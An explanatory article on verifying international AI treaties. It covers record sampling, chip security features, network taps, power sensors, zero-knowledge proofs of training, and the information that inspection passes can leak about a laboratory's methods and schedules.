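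If proving compliance were too burdensome, developers would have a reason to work elsewhere. A commenter on *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute*, the online version of Cankaya's draft, warned that serious work would move to unmonitored machines if operators had to give up the techniques that make computing fast. Someone replied that several widely used programs already give identical results under fixed conditions, at least when running finished models. That answers the concern about speed for those models, but training is harder to repeat exactly, and some developers might still move to keep their methods secret.

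### How many records are enough?

The verifier can learn a lot by checking a tiny fraction of the records. If 1 per cent of the records are non-compliant, 300 independent random picks have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The same arithmetic applies to a random sample from a chip register.

| Records checked | Chance of a find if 1% are non-compliant | Chance of a find if 0.1% are non-compliant |
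|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

The total number of records hardly affects these figures. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 300 checks would be as informative there as at a much smaller site.

But 1 per cent of 17 billion is 170 million requests. If the laboratory used a model for only 1,000 forbidden requests that day, even 10,000 random checks would have about a 0.06 per cent chance of finding one. Random sampling therefore works well for detecting violations that need a large share of a data centre, such as a big training run, but poorly for those that take only a few requests.

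The calculation also assumes that the checks detect every violation they cover. If the software detects only half of them, the 95 per cent falls to 78 per cent. A verifier making 300 checks a day would also see about 11 false alarms a year if one compliant record in 10,000 failed by accident. Cankaya warns that if the two sides routinely excused faults, a cheat could pass off real violations as faults, while treating every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. He wants the two sides to measure the usual causes of error beforehand and agree on how an investigation would proceed.

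Governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept, even when engineers can calculate the chance of detection. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year in early 1963 under a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States asked for seven, and both numbers were political judgements. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

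### Six layers of evidence

Re-execution checks only the work that a laboratory has declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the whole task into four claims that a verifier has to confirm:

- The laboratory really did the computing it declared.
- That computing obeyed the rules.
- Its known data centres did no other large-scale computing.
- It has no large hidden data centres.

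A state that wanted to cheat would look for the claim that inspectors check least well. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually cover all four claims on its own. Three use technology: security features inside AI chips, network taps, and analog sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

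Governments could start the last three soonest, which need little new technology. The published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and any of them might notice a violation in their own work. Secretly altering a chip design or a monitoring device also takes staff who might talk. But a government could give forbidden work to a small, closely watched team.

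Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their RAND working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. It covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it helps less with forbidden research on a handful of chips.

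### Chips that report on themselves

AI chips could produce the evidence themselves through confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it. As *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes it, code runs in an isolated area of the processor with encrypted memory, and the hardware produces a signed statement identifying that code. A chip could use the same features to certify that a particular model came from particular code and data.

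This method gives the fullest view of what a chip does, and some of the technology is already on sale, including in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. Harack describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a program together and then ran it on data that each kept private from the others. AFTUNE, a system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), reduces the protected hardware's work. While a provider fine-tunes a model for a customer, AFTUNE commits to hashes of the intermediate results. The customer then picks a few layers and training steps, and the protected hardware repeats only those.

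A government checking a rival faces a stronger opponent than a company checking that it got the service it paid for. Baker and colleagues cite a report by the chipmaker Intel of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in products of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Some flaws cannot be repaired after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A Chinese inspector would also have to trust security features that an American company designed.

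### Devices around the chips

Operators could add network taps to the chips they already have. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for two sides that distrust each other's electronics. A passive splitter, which is little more than joined glass fibres, sends identical copies of the light in a cable to separate processors. Each side can then calculate the hashes on its own equipment and compare them with the other's. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya wants a complete system to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

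Taps are easier to use on a data centre that answers questions than on one that trains models, because training sends far more data between chips. Baker and colleagues think a tap that could see all this traffic would require redesigning some of the hardware next to the chips.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the idea that a secret computation is useless if its results can't leave the building. The verifier picks an output at random, and the prover has to show that a permitted computation would have predicted it. If a permitted computation gives each word the prover sent a probability of 99 per cent, each word carries only about 0.014 bits of unexplained information, so a million words could hide less than 2 kilobytes. At 50 per cent, they could hide 125 kilobytes.

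Either amount is tiny compared with the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model. But a 30-kilobyte description of a new training method would fit into 125 kilobytes, so the limit would have to be much tighter to stop the results of a laboratory's secret experiment from getting out. So far the proposal includes only a plan for a prototype.

Analog sensors reveal the least about the work. For example, an inspector can compare a site's power use with what the declared work should need. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the number of operations per unit of electricity depends on the type of work, the number format and the chip speed, all of which the operator controls. A meter also can't confirm that the declared computation took place, and the paper leaves that to other methods such as re-execution.

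The remaining uncertainty can be large enough to hide a training run. If an inspector can estimate the work of 100,000 chips only to within 10 per cent, the estimate could be off by the output of 10,000 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months.

### Proving a training run mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to put a laboratory's records into a shared cluster. The laboratory's own computers would generate a mathematical proof, for example that a committed set of weights produced a given answer to a given request. The verifier could check the proof without seeing the weights.

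These proofs take far more computation than the work they describe. Cankaya cites an earlier system, zkLLM, that needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, and 100 chips could produce nearly 11,000. That makes it practical to check a sample of requests. If none of the day's proofs failed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than about 0.03 per cent of the day's requests broke the rule. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation, assuming that the computation needed keeps rising as slowly as it did in zkLLM's tests.

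Standard systems of this kind can expose a laboratory's secret methods. They hide the weights but reveal the architecture, because the verifier has to know the structure of the calculation that the proof describes.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design that would keep the architecture private and also cover training. Before training, the laboratory publishes a hash that commits it to a detailed specification of the training procedure, the data and the starting weights. During training, its chips hash selected intermediate results at every step, and network taps hash the messages between machines. The inspector then names a step. The laboratory reloads the stored weights, repeats the step on its own chips and feeds the results into a proof program, which confirms that they match the earlier hashes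 and tests the arithmetic at random points. The inspector learns that the step followed the specification but doesn't see the specification itself.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much time some parts of the process add to training. Making training exactly repeatable added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 chips. Hashing the intermediate results added another 1.6 to 3.3 per cent, which they think better software could reduce to between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. They estimate a total of about 2 to 10 per cent for a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million training run. This total excludes the cost of producing the proofs, but it is still far below the roughly 500,000-fold increase in training cost that, they say, Baker and colleagues had earlier estimated for zero-knowledge proofs.

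These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that the whole design works at a large scale. For one common way of splitting a model across chips, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that existing repeatable settings cut communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent, so the design would need custom software. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word. Both are increasingly important in leading models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a working demonstration to take about three years.

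| Design | What it hides | What the two sides must trust | Cost | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security inside AI chips | Code, data and weights, if the protection holds | The chips' designers and manufacturers | $120 billion to replace 4 million insecure chips | On sale, but doubtful against a major state |
| Network taps and re-execution | Everything except hashes and verdicts | Their own computers, the glass splitters and the guards | Target of under 10% of the hardware's price | Many parts exist, but not the whole system |
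| Analog sensors | Nearly everything about the work | The sensors, plus another check on declared work | Possibly one sensor for every chip | Sensors exist, but precise estimates don't |
| Limits on unexplained information | The records, by re-execution in an enclosure or by proof | The enclosure or the proof, but not the other side's hardware | No published figure | Prototype planned |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Weights, data and architecture | The proof software and the network taps | Estimated 2–10% on training, plus the proofs | Some parts measured |

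### When the declared code breaks the rule

A laboratory could pass all of these checks and still violate a treaty. Suppose the treaty forbids a training method, and the laboratory commits to code that contains the method and runs exactly that code. The hashes match and the re-run gives the same result, because the laboratory was honest about what it ran. Someone has to test the code against the treaty's rule to find the violation.

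Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues set this question aside in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, an April 2026 version of their paper. They aim to supply reliable evidence of what the chips computed. Others can then check that evidence for compliance, which is harder for some rules than for others.

| Rule | A test the cluster could run | What people would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Training stays below 10^26 FLOP | Count the operations in the committed run | How to count repeated calculations |
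| The laboratory runs only approved models | Compare the model's hash with the list | Which new models to approve |
| Nobody uses a model for banned purposes | Have software read a sample of requests and answers | Where a permitted use ends |
| The laboratory uses no forbidden training methods | Have software read the training code | Whether the ban covers an unfamiliar method |

Once the decisions in the last column are made, a computer can settle the first two cases with little argument. However, even a slight change to a model gives it a new hash, so every new version would need approval. The other two cases need the kind of judgement that research inspectors would have to make. Examining the weights instead of the code wouldn't avoid the problem. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current methods for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything about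 those workings to another party.

An AI auditor might read a laboratory's private files. Cankaya describes a protocol in which the auditor can give only four answers: true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits of information, but a well-chosen series of questions can extract a great deal. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. A verifier free to choose the questions could ask whether the laboratory uses a particular optimisation method, then ask about that method's settings one at a time.

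The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the form of the answers, but the verifier needs to keep some of its tests secret. Baker and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which the program lets a secret test run a model but not read its weights freely. This would work for tests of what a model can do. A test of training code, however, has to read the code, so the laboratory would have good reason to insist on seeing the questions first, even though that would also help it write code that passes.

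### Would re-execution leak the method?

Even if both sides accept the questions, the verifier's computers have to process the secrets to answer them. In 2026 a critic of one re-execution plan argued that running it on hardware the verifier trusted would probably leak algorithmic secrets and users' data. One of the plan's designers agreed that this was a potential problem, especially if the states wanted to keep their methods private.

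The two sides can limit how much information leaves the cluster, but this protects weights much better than methods. Through a hidden channel carrying 1,000 bits a second, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take about 500 years, while a 30-kilobyte memo describing a method would take four minutes. Even at one bit a second, the memo would get out in less than three days.

Cankaya accepts that even a few bits might matter when the verifier's computers are working on weights and training data. He proposes guarding this cluster much more strictly than the rest of the data centre, which is practical because it might fill only three racks. The cluster would have no outside connection except the controlled links, and every message would have to match the one produced by the laboratory's own computer. A mismatch could itself convey a bit, so he also wants an investigation to begin once the number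 of faults reaches a set limit.

With these precautions, the verifier's machine can reveal little beyond an honest verdict. But they depend on engineers having found every other way information could escape, and one mistake could expose a valuable method belonging to the laboratory.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* includes an alternative in which the laboratory's own computers do the re-run inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, so the secrets stay on those computers. Using the laboratory's machines reduces its risk of a leak but makes the result harder for the verifier to trust. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this trade-off if they became complete enough and required little enough computation.

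### Working with chips that neither side trusts

The verifier and the laboratory each have doubts about the other's chips, a problem with a long history in arms control. Researchers spent about three decades looking for electronics that both sides could trust to inspect warheads, and Cankaya says they succeeded only with extremely simple devices. He recommends that AI researchers give a shared chip very low priority.

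In his design, the cluster contains at least three separate computer systems, including one that the laboratory's government trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party supplies. All of them receive the same records, and a verdict leaves the cluster only if they agree. A rigged system can block a verdict or cause a dispute, but it can't make the others approve a false one. Both sides need to inspect only simple parts such as the glass splitters, which contain no electronics that could hide a function. The systems need different suppliers and software so that they don't share a flaw.

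Exact re-execution is slower on a different type of chip. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating one AI chip on other hardware could take about 10,000 times as much computation. That would be impractical for a whole data centre, but 300 checks would take as much computation as three million ordinary requests, less than 0.02 per cent of the 17 billion in Cankaya's example. The verifier could also re-run the work on the same type of chip as the laboratory but withhold the expected answer from the chip, so that a rigged one would have nothing to copy.

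This deals well with distrust of particular chips, but it requires guarding buildings, cables and equipment for years. Cankaya assumes cameras, sensors and perhaps guards at every monitored site. Inspectors would also have to oversee the installation, which his draft doesn't cover.

### What a series of passes gives away

Even if all of this works and a rival receives only a signed pass for each large training run, after a year it will know how many such runs the laboratory made and when. War on the Rocks argues that even this narrow data could reveal how often a laboratory experiments and how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, power use, hiring and scientific papers, the data might show when the next model was due or how quickly the state could bring more chips into use. A rival could also keep the data and analyse them again years later with better AI.

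The article therefore proposes a requirement it calls filterability. It should be technically possible to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The article leaves open whether any system could achieve this against another state.

Cankaya's design meets part of the requirement, because the laboratory sees every message that leaves and can delay or group messages to hide their timing. But the laboratory can't control what the verifier stores or infers. The verifier may also be able to tell how busy a data centre is from the number of hashes, unless the taps send the same number every hour.

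Less frequent reports would reveal less. One verdict a month for all of a country's data centres would reveal little to either side about any particular run. A forbidden run that lasts 90 days would still undergo at least two monthly checks before it finished. A shorter run might finish before the first check, so the right interval depends on how fast the other side could break the rules.

Keeping old records involves a similar choice. Cankaya wants laboratories to store them so that verifiers can re-examine them with better software. This would discourage cheating, because a cheat can only guess what future software will find. But the laboratory would also have to guard a growing archive of its own secrets, although many of its methods will lose value as they age.

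Most of what a rival could infer from passed checks concerns schedules and capacity, and would not help its engineers copy a training method. That information could still matter to a state with a large lead in AI. War on the Rocks considers a treaty requiring each side to declare its large training runs in advance, and notes that a leading state hoping for a lasting advantage would have little reason to give such warnings. Better cryptography wouldn't change that, because the state would want to hide the same runs that the treaty required it to declare.
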